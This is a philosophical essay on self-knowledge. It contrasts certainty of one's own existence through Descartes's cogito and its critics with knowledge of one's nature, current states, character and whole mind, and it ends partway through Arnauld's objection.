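# Knowing That One Exists and Knowing One's Whole Mind

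## What there is to know about oneself

In philosophy, self-knowledge usually means knowledge of one's own mental states, such as feelings, thoughts, beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) defines it this way, and most philosophers since Descartes have held that such knowledge differs markedly from knowledge of the world outside the mind. In ordinary talk the word covers more. People who hope to know themselves better mostly want to find out what their character is like, or whether they are in love. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, reviewing Quassim Cassam's *Self-Knowledge for Humans* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thinks the inscription "Know thyself" at Delphi probably served to remind worshippers that they were mortal.

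These kinds of self-knowledge are easy to confuse, so an argument that establishes one can seem to establish them all. The most important case here is the certainty of one's own existence. Augustine argued for it and Descartes built on his argument, and it is about as firm as anything a person can know. Yet someone who is certain that they exist may be ignorant of a great deal in their own mind, or wrong about it.

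### Four objects of self-knowledge

A person may know that they exist, what kind of thing they are, which thoughts and feelings they currently have, and, conceivably, their whole mind.

Certainty of existence is the certainty, whenever one is thinking, that one exists. Descartes reached it in the *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641) by the reasoning philosophers call the cogito, that whoever is thinking cannot doubt their own existence while thinking. He saw that this left much about himself unknown, and wrote in the next paragraph, "I do not yet know with sufficient clearness what I am". A little later he gives a partial answer, that he is a thinking thing, and asks whether he is anything else besides. He considers that the body whose existence he has been doubting might be no different from the self he knows, but says he cannot settle the point yet.

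Thomas Aquinas had drawn the same line in the thirteenth century, in Question 87 of the *Summa Theologiae*. He held that the mere presence of Socrates' mind is enough for Socrates to perceive that he has one, since he perceives that he understands things. Knowing the nature of the mind, however, takes "a careful and subtle inquiry", which is why many people are ignorant of it and many have been wrong about it. Two centuries earlier, Avicenna had imagined a person newly created and floating in a void, with every sense disabled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) recounts his argument that such a person would still be self-aware. If Avicenna is right, the floating person is self-aware without knowing of any body, but what this shows about the person's nature is a separate question.

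"What kind of thing" one is can mean a soul or a body, but it can also mean a human being, with the habits of mind that human beings have. Carruthers complains that Cassam leaves this out. In his view, much of what is worth knowing about oneself comes from what psychologists have discovered about people in general, such as their reliance on stereotypes they would disown. A student can learn all that from a textbook without learning what she is feeling this afternoon. A small child with toothache knows that it hurts but has no opinion on what kind of thing is in pain.

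So a person can have one of these kinds of knowledge without another, though existence is a slightly special case. The child may never have thought "I exist", and to that extent knows about the pain without knowing that they exist. But the child only has to think it to be certain of it. The same is true of anyone who can think about themselves, and it is not true of anything else on the list.

Each of these is self-knowledge proper only if the person would express it by saying "I". Oedipus knew of the prophecy that the son of Laius and Jocasta would kill Laius long before he knew that he was that son. Until then, he had a true belief about himself without knowing that it was about himself.

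### How much is the whole mind?

Total self-knowledge would be knowledge of everything in one's own mind, but "everything" can be read more or less broadly. On a narrow reading, it covers every thought, sensation, wish and other state present in the mind now. Someone could know of all these states and still know very little about each one. For example, someone who glances at a speckled hen knows that they have a visual experience of a speckled hen, but cannot say how many speckles there are. (Gilbert Ryle put this puzzle to A. J. Ayer, who held that in such cases we directly see an appearance of the hen.) The experience may have no definite number of speckles, in which case there is nothing to miss. But if it does have one, the person knows of the experience without knowing all its features. Knowing of every present state is therefore a weaker achievement than knowing every feature of each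 state.

At any given time, people are not thinking about most of what they believe. A standing belief, such as the belief that there is lemonade in the refrigerator, consists at least partly in tendencies, such as going to the refrigerator when one wants lemonade and being surprised to find none there. Character consists in tendencies to an even greater degree. In *Knowing Yourself* (2014), a chapter of the same book, Cassam describes a fictional man called Woody who folds his clothes carefully, labels documents at length and quarrels with his teenage children about bedrooms that are tidy by teenage standards. Woody can know on each occasion that he is irritated, and that the mess is the cause, without knowing that he is fastidious. He may not have the concept, or may never have thought to apply it to himself. He has to infer the trait from the irritations.

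There is evidence that people can know their own character without remembering their past. In *Sameness and the self* (2014), the psychologist Stanley Klein describes D.B., a man of 79 who suffered brain damage from lack of oxygen after a cardiac arrest. D.B. could not recall anything he had ever done or experienced, and did not know the year of his birth. Klein and his colleagues asked him on two occasions which of a list of personality traits described him, and asked the daughter he lived with to rate him on the same traits. His answers were consistent across the two sessions and agreed with hers, and on both measures he did as well as healthy people his age. He could not describe his daughter's traits accurately, so he was not simply drawing on general knowledge of what people are like.

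Other researchers, however, have reported patients with brain injuries who misjudge their own traits. Klein replies that a person's beliefs about their character remain stable, whether or not other people agree with them. D.B.'s daughter did agree with his beliefs about himself. D.B. also told Klein that he had, of course, lived a long life. This claim goes well beyond certainty that one exists, which concerns only the time at which one is thinking, and he could not have supported it with a single remembered event.

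One can also know what causes one's states and what they mean. In a 1977 experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection*, people had to say which of four identical pairs of stockings was of the highest quality. They favored the leftmost pair by almost four to one, yet nobody gave its position as a reason, and those whom the experimenters asked about position denied that it had influenced them. The participants presumably knew which pair they preferred, but they did not know why. Wilson later accepted that the studies bear only on the unconscious sources of decisions and leave open how well people know their current conscious states.

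Meaning is different from cause, though in practice people look for both at once. In an example from the philosopher Krista Lawlor, a woman named Katherine is standing by her son's crib when the words "have another" go through her head. She knows she has had the thought, but she does not yet know whether it expresses a wish for another child or is an idle daydream. To find out, she imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy, and concludes that the wish is real. Katherine is interpreting her thought. Interpretation means using evidence, language and context to work out what a thought, feeling or action means or comes from. How much of ordinary self-knowledge works like this is disputed.

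### Being conscious, reflecting and knowing

Jean-Paul Sartre described a man counting the cigarettes in a case. The man attends to the cigarettes and gives no thought to the fact that he is counting, but if someone asks what he is doing, he answers at once, "I am counting," without having to work it out. Sartre belonged to phenomenology, the school that studies experience as people live through it. Phenomenologists hold that every conscious experience includes this kind of awareness, which they call pre-reflective self-awareness because it is present before any reflection on the experience. Other philosophers explain consciousness by a further mental state directed at the experience, but Sartre's description of the man is hard to dispute.

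Reflection is a further act of thinking about one's own thoughts or feelings. If a doctor asks you to describe the pain in your right foot, you turn your attention to the pain and try to say what it is like. A person can be conscious all day and reflect very little.

Knowing something about oneself also requires a true judgement and adequate grounds for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness*, pre-reflective awareness is necessary for first-person knowledge but not sufficient. Many animals presumably have this awareness but lack the means to ascribe experiences to themselves. Reflection can also go wrong. If I judge that I am hungry, I cannot be wrong about who has the feeling, but I may be mistaking thirst for hunger.

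These distinctions bear on an old and attractive thesis. Self-transparency is the thesis that whatever is in a mind is known to that mind. Textbooks routinely credit Descartes with it, as Elliot Samuel Paul (2018) observes, although scholars dispute whether he held it. It has two halves:

- Self-intimation: if I am in a mental state, I know that I am. This excludes ignorance.
- Infallibility: if I believe I am in a mental state, I am in it. This excludes error.

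Infallibility and self-intimation do not imply each other. If everything I believe about my present states is true, but I have some states about which I believe nothing, then I am infallible but my states are not self-intimating. If I always notice a state when it is there, but sometimes also believe it is there when it is absent, then my states are self-intimating but I am fallible.

Self-intimation seems to fail whenever a jealous lover does not recognise the jealousy. The lover may have no belief about it, rather than a false one, even though everyone else can see it. The thesis can still look like a truism if one assumes that being in a mental state just is being conscious of it, and that being conscious of it just is knowing about it. Both assumptions are open to doubt. The jealous lover is a reason to doubt the first. The man with the cigarettes is a reason to doubt the second, since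 one can be aware of what one is doing without having formed any judgement about it.

Infallibility about one's own mind has an easy counterexample. If a usually reliable friend accuses me of being angry with her, and I believe her when I am not angry, I have a false belief about my own state. A defender can fairly reply that the thesis only covers beliefs formed by introspection, that is, by attending to one's own mind. But introspective beliefs can be false too. In *Calibrating Introspection*, the philosopher Maja Spener describes someone who attends to how they feel and judges that they are feeling exhausted and low when really they are very hungry.

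### Maria

Over lunch, a friend tells Maria about getting a promotion. Maria is certain she is glad about it. That evening she snaps at the friend over something trivial. A week later, after thinking back on the evening, she concludes that she was envious.

At lunch Maria is certain that she exists, or can be by thinking the thought. She also knows that she is glad, and later events need not show that she was wrong, because people can be glad for a friend and envious of the same friend at the same time. If she was already envious at lunch, she did not recognise it, and she is a counterexample to self-intimation. She is not yet a counterexample to infallibility, which as defined concerns the states a person believes themselves to be in. Certainty that she is glad is easy to confuse with certainty that she is only glad. If she had thought "there is no envy in this", she would have been mistaken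 about her own mind, but strictly that mistake would also count against self-intimation rather than infallibility.

In the evening she is conscious of her annoyance, much as the man with the cigarettes is conscious of counting. She may not reflect on it, but if somebody asked, she would probably say, correctly, that she was annoyed. But she does not know the cause. If she blames a tiring day, she is like the people who explained their choice by the quality of the stockings.

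A week later the feeling is in the past, and Maria has to interpret it from what she remembers of the evening and what she understands about envy and how it makes people behave. If she is right, and her grounds are good enough, she now knows something about her past and about the cause of her outburst. She may also have begun to learn something about her character, although one bad evening is thin evidence for that. Her conclusion is not more reliable because it came later or is less flattering, and it may be wrong, since she might just have been tired.

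It is also unclear what she would be right about. Cassam discusses a close parallel in Proust, whose narrator Marcel decides after careful self-analysis that he no longer loves Albertine, then is in anguish when he hears that she has left. Cassam thinks Marcel loved her all along and discovers this by inferring it from his anguish. Martha Nussbaum thinks the suffering itself makes up the love, so Marcel did not love Albertine while he was denying it. If Cassam is right, Maria was probably envious at lunch. If Nussbaum is right, there may have been no envy until the evening, in which case Maria had missed nothing at lunch.

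Maria does not need a view on any of these occasions about what kind of thing she is, and she never comes close to knowing her whole mind in any sense of the phrase. At lunch she was already as certain that she existed as she was a week later.

Descartes thought that this certainty extended well beyond his own existence. Even if he were dreaming, he wrote, it was certain that he seemed to see light, hear a noise and feel heat. By the end of the Second Meditation he had concluded that nothing was easier for him to know than his own mind. Maria's case gives some reason to hesitate over that conclusion. Why is a person's own existence so certain to them, and does the same certainty extend to what they are, to what they are thinking and feeling now, or to their whole mind?

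## The certainty that one exists

At the start of the Second Meditation, Descartes has resolved to treat whatever he can doubt as if it were false. He supposes that everything he sees is unreal, that his memory misleads him and that he has no body. To keep to his resolution, he imagines a supremely powerful and cunning evil spirit that does everything it can to deceive him. The spirit serves as a test even for someone who doesn't believe in it. A belief passes if it would have to be true however hard the spirit tried to deceive the person who holds it.

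### The deceiver needs someone to deceive

In the *Meditations on First Philosophy*, Descartes reaches the first belief that survives his doubt through a short series of questions. He asks whether some God puts his thoughts into his mind, or whether he produces them himself and so is at least something. But he has already denied that he has senses or a body, and he does not know whether he could exist without them. He has also convinced himself that the world contains nothing, not even minds, and he asks whether this means that he does not exist. He answers that it does not, because if he convinced himself of something, he certainly existed. He then returns to the idea that a spirit is deceiving him. If so, he exists, and the spirit "will never bring it about that I should be nothing" as long as he thinks he is something. He concludes that the proposition "I am, I exist" is necessarily true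 whenever he utters it or conceives it in his mind.

To deceive people is to get them to believe something false, so the spirit can deceive only someone who exists. Suppose that I falsely believe I exist. Since the belief is false, I do not exist. But I must exist to hold even a false belief, so the supposition leads to a contradiction. There is no such contradiction in supposing that I am wrong to believe I have hands, or that I am wrong about arithmetic. In the Third Meditation, Descartes finds that while he attends to the sum of two and three, he can no more doubt that it is five than he can doubt that he exists. Yet he allows that a sufficiently powerful God could have made him go wrong even there, in which case his belief about the sum would simply be false. But if I am deceived about anything, I exist, so my belief that I exist is true.

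The argument assumes that a false belief needs a believer and that the believer is the one who says "I". The most serious objections to the cogito are to these assumptions, though both look too obvious to mention.

The step "If I convinced myself of something, I certainly existed" is shakier than the rest of the passage, because it is about the past and Descartes has just supposed that his memory is worthless. *Descartes' Flash of Insight*, an article defending the cogito, takes the past tense to show that the same "I" has to last long enough to complete a thought. That may be so, but the need for a lasting thinker is not evidence that there was one. The conclusion is safer because Descartes puts it in the present tense. He soon adds that his existence is certain "only for as long as I am thinking", since if he stopped thinking altogether he might cease to exist.

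Augustine had used much the same reasoning in *The City of God*, in the early fifth century. When sceptics asked what he would say if he were mistaken, he replied, "If I am mistaken, I am," because someone who does not exist cannot be mistaken. His version is in one way simpler than Descartes's, because any ordinary mistake is enough and the reader does not have to imagine an evil spirit. When a correspondent pointed out the passage in 1640, Descartes looked it up and agreed that it proved the certainty of our existence. He added that Augustine went on to look for an image of the Trinity in us, whereas he himself used the point to show that the "I" who thinks is an immaterial substance.

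### Walking and seeming to walk

Pierre Gassendi, a philosopher and priest who wrote the fifth set of objections to the *Meditations*, thought Descartes's argument was needlessly roundabout, because Descartes could have inferred his existence from any other action. Gassendi is right as a matter of logic. Nobody can walk without existing, so "I am walking, therefore I am" is as valid as "I am thinking, therefore I am".

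Descartes replied that thinking was the only one of his actions he was completely certain of. People often dream that they are walking while their bodies lie still, so the premise "I am walking" may be false, and inferring a conclusion from it, even validly, leaves that conclusion doubtful. If "I am walking" means only that I am conscious of walking, or seem to myself to be walking, the premise is certain, because seeming to walk is a kind of thinking. But then it shows only that the mind having this thought exists, not that a body is moving. New World Encyclopedia's *Cogito ergo sum* says more generally that whatever has a property exists, but thinking is the only property the doubter cannot doubt having.

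By "seem", Descartes means the experience itself, which is there whether or not anything outside the mind corresponds to it. In "the train seems to be late", by contrast, the word expresses a cautious guess about the train. Because Descartes means the experience itself, he counts seeming to see or to feel as thinking. In the Second Replies, his answer to another set of objections, he defines thought as covering everything in us of which we are immediately conscious, including willing, imagining and sensing.

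### Inference, intuition or performance

Descartes did not describe the step from thinking to existing in the same way every time, and his readers have never agreed about it. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) he had written "I am thinking, therefore I exist", and "therefore" normally marks an inference. The textbook version is a syllogism:

1. Whatever thinks exists.
2. I am thinking.
3. Therefore I exist.

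The Second Replies reject this syllogism. Anyone who reasoned that way would have to know the first premise beforehand, whereas people actually learn it by finding in their own case that they could not think without existing. This objection rules out the syllogism but not every kind of inference. One can infer a conclusion from a single premise without using a general principle, as when someone hears that Anna is Ben's mother and concludes at once that Ben has a mother.

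Modern logic seems to make the single-premise version easy to prove. Let *a* stand for me and *B* for thinking. Then "I am thinking" becomes *B(a)*, "I exist" becomes "there is something identical with *a*", and standard logic has the theorem

*B(a)* → ∃*x* (*x* = *a*).

The logician Jaakko Hintikka (2021), in *Cogito, ergo sum*, the Portuguese translation of a paper first published in 1962, thinks this proof is worthless. Standard logic yields the theorem only because it assumes that every name stands for something that exists, so writing "I am thinking" as *B(a)* already grants that I exist. Without that assumption, the formula is no longer provable. Hintikka remarks that Hamlet thought a great many things, but it does not follow that he existed. On this reading, Hintikka compares the cogito to the bad argument that Homer existed because he was either a Greek or a barbarian and could not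 have been either without existing.

The Hamlet example does not show that someone can think without existing, because Hamlet both thinks and exists in the play and does neither outside it. The charge of circularity is more serious. If I have to know that I exist before I can accept "I am thinking", the inference cannot remove a doubt about my existence. But whether I have to know this first is in dispute. Someone might be aware of thinking before considering whether they exist, and for that person the inference would be useful as well as valid.

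In the Second Replies, Descartes prefers to say that one recognises one's existence "by a simple intuition of the mind". An intuition, for him, is a clear and attentive mind's grasp of something, so easy that it leaves no room for doubt. His unfinished *Rules for the Direction of the Mind* gives as examples that one exists and that one thinks. He also held there that one can intuit that one thing follows from another, if this takes only a single step of reasoning. So an intuition may contain a "therefore", which removes some of the conflict with the inferential reading.

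*Descartes' Flash of Insight* explains Descartes' changes of wording by separating the order in which one discovers the cogito from the order in which one explains it. The discoverer sees that "I am thinking" and "I exist" are inseparable, and needs no argument. When critics fail to see this, Descartes has to give them an argument in a form they will accept, and that argument uses the general principle. This plausibly explains why he talks in both ways, but not why this intuition deserves trust when others do not. Calling it simple will hardly satisfy anyone who has been wrong about simple things they were confident of.

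In his own reading, Hintikka tries to say what the intuition consists in. He starts by defining existential inconsistency. If a term *a*, such as a name or a pronoun, picks out an individual, then it is *existentially inconsistent* for that individual to utter a sentence *p* if and only if "*p*, and *a* exists" is inconsistent. The logic used to judge the inconsistency must not assume that every name has a bearer, or "De Gaulle does not exist" would be contradictory no matter who said it.

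If De Gaulle says "De Gaulle does not exist", adding that the speaker exists gives "De Gaulle does not exist, and De Gaulle exists". This is a contradiction, so his utterance is existentially inconsistent. If Descartes could have said the same words, the result would have been "De Gaulle does not exist, and Descartes exists", which is consistent. A newspaper could also print the sentence and readers would understand it, so the problem is with De Gaulle's saying it, not with the sentence itself.

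The qualification about the speaker is unnecessary for "I", because "I" refers to whoever is speaking. "I do not exist, and I exist" is a contradiction whoever says it. "I do not exist" is therefore existentially inconsistent for everyone, and Hintikka calls its opposite, "I exist", existentially self-verifying. "I do not exist" is still meaningful, and can be part of a longer true sentence, such as "There are possible histories of the world in which I do not exist".

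People usually say things to get others to believe them, but nobody can get a hearer to believe "I do not exist" by saying it, at least if the hearer knows who is speaking. Descartes is both speaker and hearer, so he doesn't need to speak aloud. He tries to convince himself that he does not exist, and the attempt defeats itself. On this reading, "cogito" refers to the attempt rather than stating a premise, and the certainty results from the attempt somewhat as music results from playing. Hintikka thinks "By thinking I perceive my existence" would have been less misleading, and notes that Aquinas had come close to it. Aquinas wrote that nobody can think, with assent, that they do not exist, because in thinking anything at all they perceive that they exist. The words "with assent" are needed because Descartes can entertain the possibility that he does not exist as easily as anyone else can,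 but cannot persuade himself of it.

The reading explains why the certainty lasts only while one is thinking, and why walking cannot replace thinking, since walking is not an attempt to believe anything. It also explains why "Everyone who thinks exists" cannot replace the cogito. If "everyone" ranges over people who actually exist, the sentence is trivial, and one can derive "I exist" from it only by adding "I exist" as a premise.

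The definition, however, leaves out the performance, because it compares two sentences and does not mention any act of thinking or speaking. "I am not thinking and I exist" is consistent, since a person might exist in a dreamless sleep. So "I am not thinking" is not existentially inconsistent, although anyone who thinks it thereby makes it false. Douglas Walton (1977), in *Performative and Existential Self-Verifyingness*, asked whether Hintikka was working with one concept or two. The example suggests there are two, and that Descartes needs both, because "I am thinking" has to be as secure as "I exist".

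Roger Mitton (1972), in *Professor Hintikka on Descartes' "Cogito"*, attacked the performance itself. He imagined a millionaire who records his will on tape, beginning "Now that I do not exist". When the tape is played after his death, the words seem to be a true assertion. Likewise, kidnappers might kill a man and then broadcast a recording of him saying "I am alive and well". Mitton allows that one can rule these cases out by insisting that people assert things only at the moment of speaking. But he argues that "I do not exist" would then always defeat itself because the hearer knows that whoever asserts something exists, notices that someone is asserting something, and concludes that the speaker exists. This is the inference from thinking to existing, which the performance was supposed to replace. Moreover, "It is raining" will convince Descartes the hearer as well as "I do not exist"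 will if he knows that whoever asserts something exists, and neither sentence will convince him if he doesn't.

Hintikka later softened his position. In a 1963 paper, which Walton quotes, he wrote that the cogito could be an inference as well as a performance, so long as part of what justifies the inference is that "I think, but I do not exist" is existentially inconsistent. Walton replied that the words "I think" contribute nothing to the inconsistency, because "I do not exist" is existentially inconsistent by itself and remains so whatever one adds to it. "I walk, but I do not exist" would do just as well, so Hintikka's account is again open to Gassendi's objection that Descartes could have inferred his existence from any of his actions.

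Fred Feldman criticised Hintikka's reading in the *Philosophical Review* in 1973. Hintikka replied in 1989 that Feldman had treated "existentially self-verifying" almost as if it were the middle term of a syllogism: "I exist" has this property, whatever has it is certain, and so "I exist" is certain. Hintikka said that this distorted his paper, and that showing when and why an existentially inconsistent sentence is absurd to utter takes a great deal of further argument. He compared Descartes to Mark Twain, who might prove his existence to a sceptic by walking up and saying "I exist". Hintikka now said that any other remark would have done equally well for Twain, and any other act of thinking for Descartes. He added that trying to deny his own existence is only the most dramatic way for Descartes to prove it, since Descartes is trying to deny everything.

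This answers Feldman but concedes most of Mitton's point. In 1962 Hintikka had insisted that the act had to be the attempt to think that one does not exist, and not just any mental act, such as willing or feeling. Twain's remark convinces the sceptic because the sceptic can see and hear him make it. An act of thinking likewise convinces the thinker only if the thinker is aware of it. The performance must therefore rely on the same awareness of one's own thinking that the inference took as its premise and that Descartes called an intuition. The three readings are thus closer than the debate suggests.

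### "If I think, I exist" and "I exist"

The conditional statement "if I think, I exist" is easily confused with the categorical statement "I exist". The conditional is true of me even while I sleep without dreaming, and it remains true if "walk" or "sneeze" replaces "think". It does not establish that anything exists. Descartes makes this point in his *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), where he grants that one must first know that whatever thinks must exist, but sets this aside as a simple notion that gives no knowledge of any existing thing. To get from the conditional to "I exist", I need the further fact that I am thinking.

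The word "necessarily" in Descartes's conclusion applies to the whole conditional. Necessarily, if I am thinking that I exist, then I exist. It does not follow that I exist necessarily. My parents might never have met, in which case I would not have existed, so the cogito gives me certainty about a fact that could easily have been otherwise.

If I doubt that I am thinking, I am thinking, since doubting is thinking. If the evil spirit makes it falsely appear to me that I am thinking, something is still appearing to me, and that is also thinking in Descartes's broad sense. So the word "thinking" in "I am thinking" looks safe, but whether the word "I" is safe is a separate question.

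### Who is thinking?

Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century German physicist known for his aphorisms, suggested that "I am thinking" already says too much. As *Descartes' Flash of Insight* quotes him, "one should say 'it thinks', just as one says 'it flashes'". The "it" is the one in "it is raining", which does not stand for anything that does the raining. On the usual understanding his objection runs as follows:

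1. When I attend to my own mind under Descartes's doubt, I am aware that thinking is going on.
2. I am not aware, over and above this, of something that does the thinking.
3. At this stage I may accept only what I am aware of.
4. So I may accept that there is thinking, and may not yet accept that I am thinking.

Since the cogito needs "I am thinking", it does not get as far as "I exist".

Friedrich Nietzsche enlarged on this in *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), where he mocks philosophers who believe in "immediate certainties". Section 16 finds several assumptions packed into "I think", among them that something must do the thinking, that thinking is the effect of some being, and that I already know what thinking is. The argument about the last of these is the most definite:

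1. To judge that I am thinking, I must be able to tell thinking from willing and feeling.
2. I can tell them apart only by comparing my present state with other states that I know.
3. A judgement that depends on such a comparison is not immediately certain.
4. So "I think" is not immediately certain.

In section 17, Nietzsche argues that I do not choose when a thought comes, so it falsifies the facts to make "I" the condition of "think". Even "it thinks" goes too far, because the "it" is an interpretation of the process, not part of it. We follow a habit of grammar when we reason that thinking is an activity, that every activity needs an agent, and that there must therefore be an agent. Nietzsche compares this agent to the atom, the lump of matter that physicists once thought forces had to reside in and later learned to do without.

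Nietzsche's argument in section 16 does little to weaken Descartes's position. Descartes counts willing and feeling as thinking, so if I mistook an act of will for a thought in the narrow sense, "I am thinking" would still be true. Nietzsche could reply that I still need a concept of thinking in the broad sense, and must have got it from somewhere. Descartes would agree, since he never supposed that someone without concepts could go through the Second Meditation.

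Nietzsche is right that thoughts come when they wish, but this shows only that I do not produce all my thoughts. I may still have them, just as a headache comes unbidden and is still mine. Descartes wondered whether some God was putting thoughts into his mind, and concluded that he would exist all the same. Section 17 also raises the suspicion that we believe in thinkers because our verbs have subjects. Even if that is where the belief comes from, it may still be true, but a doubter who has promised to accept nothing doubtful ought to take the suspicion seriously.

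Boris Hennig's *Lichtenberg's Point* argues that Lichtenberg's "it is thinking" reminds us that we are often the passive subject, or medium, of our thoughts, and does not describe a thought without a subject. Since Descartes never claimed that we actively produce all our thoughts, Hennig thinks the remark does not threaten the cogito. Other scholars take Lichtenberg to have held that the self is no more than a series of connected thoughts. If Hennig is right, Lichtenberg did not make the stronger objection that there can be thought without a subject. But that objection is no weaker without his support, and philosophers have continued to answer it.

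The best-known answer is Bernard Williams's, from his 1978 book on Descartes. Suppose we describe all thinking impersonally, and report that it is thought that the shop is shut and that it is thought that it is raining. We cannot conclude that it is thought that the shop is shut and it is raining, because Maria may think the one and her friend the other, with nobody thinking both. We need some way to keep the thoughts apart, such as "it is thought here" and "it is thought there". But these are not ordinary places, and they are most naturally understood as thinkers. Williams concluded that Lichtenberg's formula cannot stand alone.

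Derek Parfit later replied that one could sort thoughts by the lives they belong to, and describe a life as a series of connected events without mentioning a person who has them. This seems possible, so Williams has not shown that the thinker is anything beyond the connections. Williams himself stressed that his argument does not help someone confined to their own present thoughts, who has no others to keep apart from them. He thought that Lichtenberg shared Descartes's "deepest error", since both start from a point of view that gives no idea of thoughts occurring anywhere else. *Descartes' Flash of Insight* disputes this, relying on the meditator's struggle with the deceiver and on his question whether he might be the author of his own thoughts. Williams's complaint was about what the meditator can conceive, and somebody who wonders whether another mind is interfering with his own already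 has the idea of another mind, even if he has never had any reason to think there is one.

Christopher Peacocke defends the step from thinking to "I am thinking" with two claims. The first is that a conscious event, by its nature, has a subject. The second is that "I", by the rule that governs its meaning, refers to the thinker of the thought in which it occurs. So whenever someone moves from their own conscious thinking to the judgement "I am thinking", the judgement must be true, and they are entitled to make it without further evidence. Peacocke extends this argument to what he calls the second cogito, the claim that the same subject thinks, wills and imagines.

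Giovanni Merlo (2019), in *A Defence of Lichtenberg*, takes the other side of this debate. He uses a thought experiment about two communities with radically different conceptions of the metaphysics of the self to suggest that nobody can justifiably move from awareness of a mental activity to "I am doing this" without presupposing a substantive claim about what selves are, which reason alone cannot establish. We can imagine a similar case in which people believe that conscious thoughts belong to families. They might notice the same thinking that we notice in ourselves and say "We are thinking". They may be wrong, but it is hard to see how introspection alone could correct them.

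Peacocke can reply that a step may be safe even if the person who takes it has no idea why. We rely on memory, for example, without a theory of memory. This seems to me a good reply for ordinary knowledge, and it lets most people say that they know they exist. But Descartes promised to withhold assent wherever he could find a reason for doubt, and the suggestion that there might be thinking without a thinker is such a reason until someone answers it. So Merlo's argument is stronger against Descartes than against the ordinary claim to know that one exists.

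In "The First Person", a lecture published in 1975, Elizabeth Anscombe questioned an assumption that both sides share, that "I" refers to something. If it did, she argued, someone who used it could never pick out the wrong object or fail to pick one out. She imagines floating in a tank of tepid water, anaesthetised and unable to see, speak or touch herself, and telling herself, "I won't let this happen again!" She cannot sense her body, yet "I" works as well as ever. She thought the only object sure to be present in such a case would be whatever is thinking the thought, a Cartesian self. But nothing would assure her that the same self was thinking from one "I" to the next, or that there was only one of them. She rejected such selves, and so concluded that "I" does not refer.

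The usual reply is that the guarantee comes from the rule that "I" refers to whoever uses it, and the user need not have anything present to the senses or mind. Anscombe foresaw the rule and objected that it explains too little. A person can speak of someone who is in fact herself without realising it, as Oedipus did. To exclude such cases, the rule must require that she mean to speak of *herself*, which is the idea it was supposed to explain. Anscombe is probably right that the rule does not explain what it is to think of oneself as oneself, but it may still fix what "I" refers to, which is all the cogito requires. Nor did she doubt her own existence. She held that "I am standing" is true when the person Elizabeth Anscombe is standing. If she is right, the meditator is wrong to look for an object that "I" names, but a human being is still meditating.

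### How far the certainty reaches

Someone who doubts whether thoughts need thinkers is still certain that this thinking is going on. Even a deceiver could not make them wrong about this, because doubting it is itself thinking. To conclude "I exist", they must also accept that thinking belongs to a thinker and that "I" refers to the thinker of the thought in which it occurs. The second claim is close to being a fact about the word "I". The first is more than that, though few people can seriously disbelieve it, and Williams's difficulty shows how hard it is to describe more than one stream of thought without bringing thinkers back in. If "thinker" means only whatever has the thought, which might even be a body or a connected series of thoughts, there is little left to doubt. If it means a single thing that lies behind the thoughts and produces them, Lichtenberg and Nietzsche are right that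 the cogito does not prove that such a thing exists.

The certainty lasts as long as the thought does. I can renew it whenever I like, but my belief that I had the same certainty a minute ago rests on memory. Descartes notes in the *Discourse* that if he had merely stopped thinking, he would have had no reason to believe that he existed at that time, though he might still have existed. He later argued that the mind always thinks, even in the womb, and that we forget these early thoughts because the infant brain keeps no traces of them. If so, thinking has no gaps, but this is a theory about minds and lacks the certainty of "I exist".

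The certainty that one exists covers both the thinker's existence and the fact that some thought is going on. Each of us can reach it only for ourselves, in the first person. You can infer that I exist from the sentences I write, but you might be wrong.

As Hennig puts it, the cogito takes us from "I am thinking" to "I, insofar as I am thinking, exist", much as we can say what a judge does as a judge without saying anything about her as a gardener. It leaves open what may be true of me insofar as I am not thinking. I might be a body, or I might have begun a moment ago. I might be the author of my thoughts or only the place where they occur, and there might be much in my mind besides the thought I am having now. Descartes went on at once to say that he was a thinking thing, but Kant later objected that we can learn nothing from the "I" of "I think" about what sort of thing the thinker is.

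## Knowing that one exists and knowing what one is

Once Descartes is certain that he exists, in the Second Meditation, he asks what he is. He goes through what he used to believe about himself and rejects whatever the evil spirit might be deceiving him about. He used to believe that he had a face, hands and limbs, and that he ate, walked, perceived things and thought. But he is now supposing that he has no body, and eating, walking and perceiving all need one. He has also seemed to perceive many things in dreams that he had not perceived. Only thinking is left, so he concludes that, strictly speaking, he is a thing that thinks, meaning one that doubts, understands, affirms, denies, wants, refuses, imagines and has sensations.

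Descartes published the *Meditations* with several sets of objections and his replies, which *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies* (2006) presents in modern English. In one set, Thomas Hobbes agreed that "I am a thing that thinks" but objected when Descartes added "that is, a mind or intellect". Hobbes thought that arguing "I am using my intellect, hence I am intellect" was like arguing "I am walking, therefore I am a walk". He held that a thinker is distinct from its thinking and may well be a body. Descartes replied that by "intellect" he meant the thing that has the power of thought, and that he had left open until the Sixth Meditation whether that thing was a body. Hobbes also claimed that the thinker must be a body, because we can understand whatever performs an act only as something material. Descartes rightly answered that an act needs something to perform it, but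 that it does not follow that this something is a body.

"I am a thing that thinks" is ambiguous. If Descartes means that thinking is all he has so far found in himself, the claim is almost as safe as "I exist". If he means that there is nothing more to him, the claim implies that he is not a body, which he has not yet proved. He told Gassendi, in the fifth set of *Objections* and *Replies*, that "belonging to me" is quite different from "belonging to my knowledge of myself". In the Second Meditation he had claimed only that, so far as he knew himself, he was nothing but a thinking thing.

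### Arnauld's triangle

The proof that he is not a body comes in the Sixth Meditation. It runs roughly as follows:

1. God could create anything that I clearly and distinctly understand, exactly as I understand it.
2. So if I can clearly and distinctly understand one thing apart from another, God could separate them, and they are two things, not one.
3. I have a clear and distinct idea of myself as something that thinks and does not take up space, and of body as something that takes up space and does not think.
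4. So I am distinct from my body and can exist without it.

Antoine Arnauld, a theologian still in his twenties, wrote the fourth set of objections. He asked how Descartes gets from being aware of nothing but thinking in his own essence to the conclusion that there is nothing else in it. A thing's essence is what it cannot exist without. Arnauld suspected that the same reasoning would prove a falsehood in geometry.

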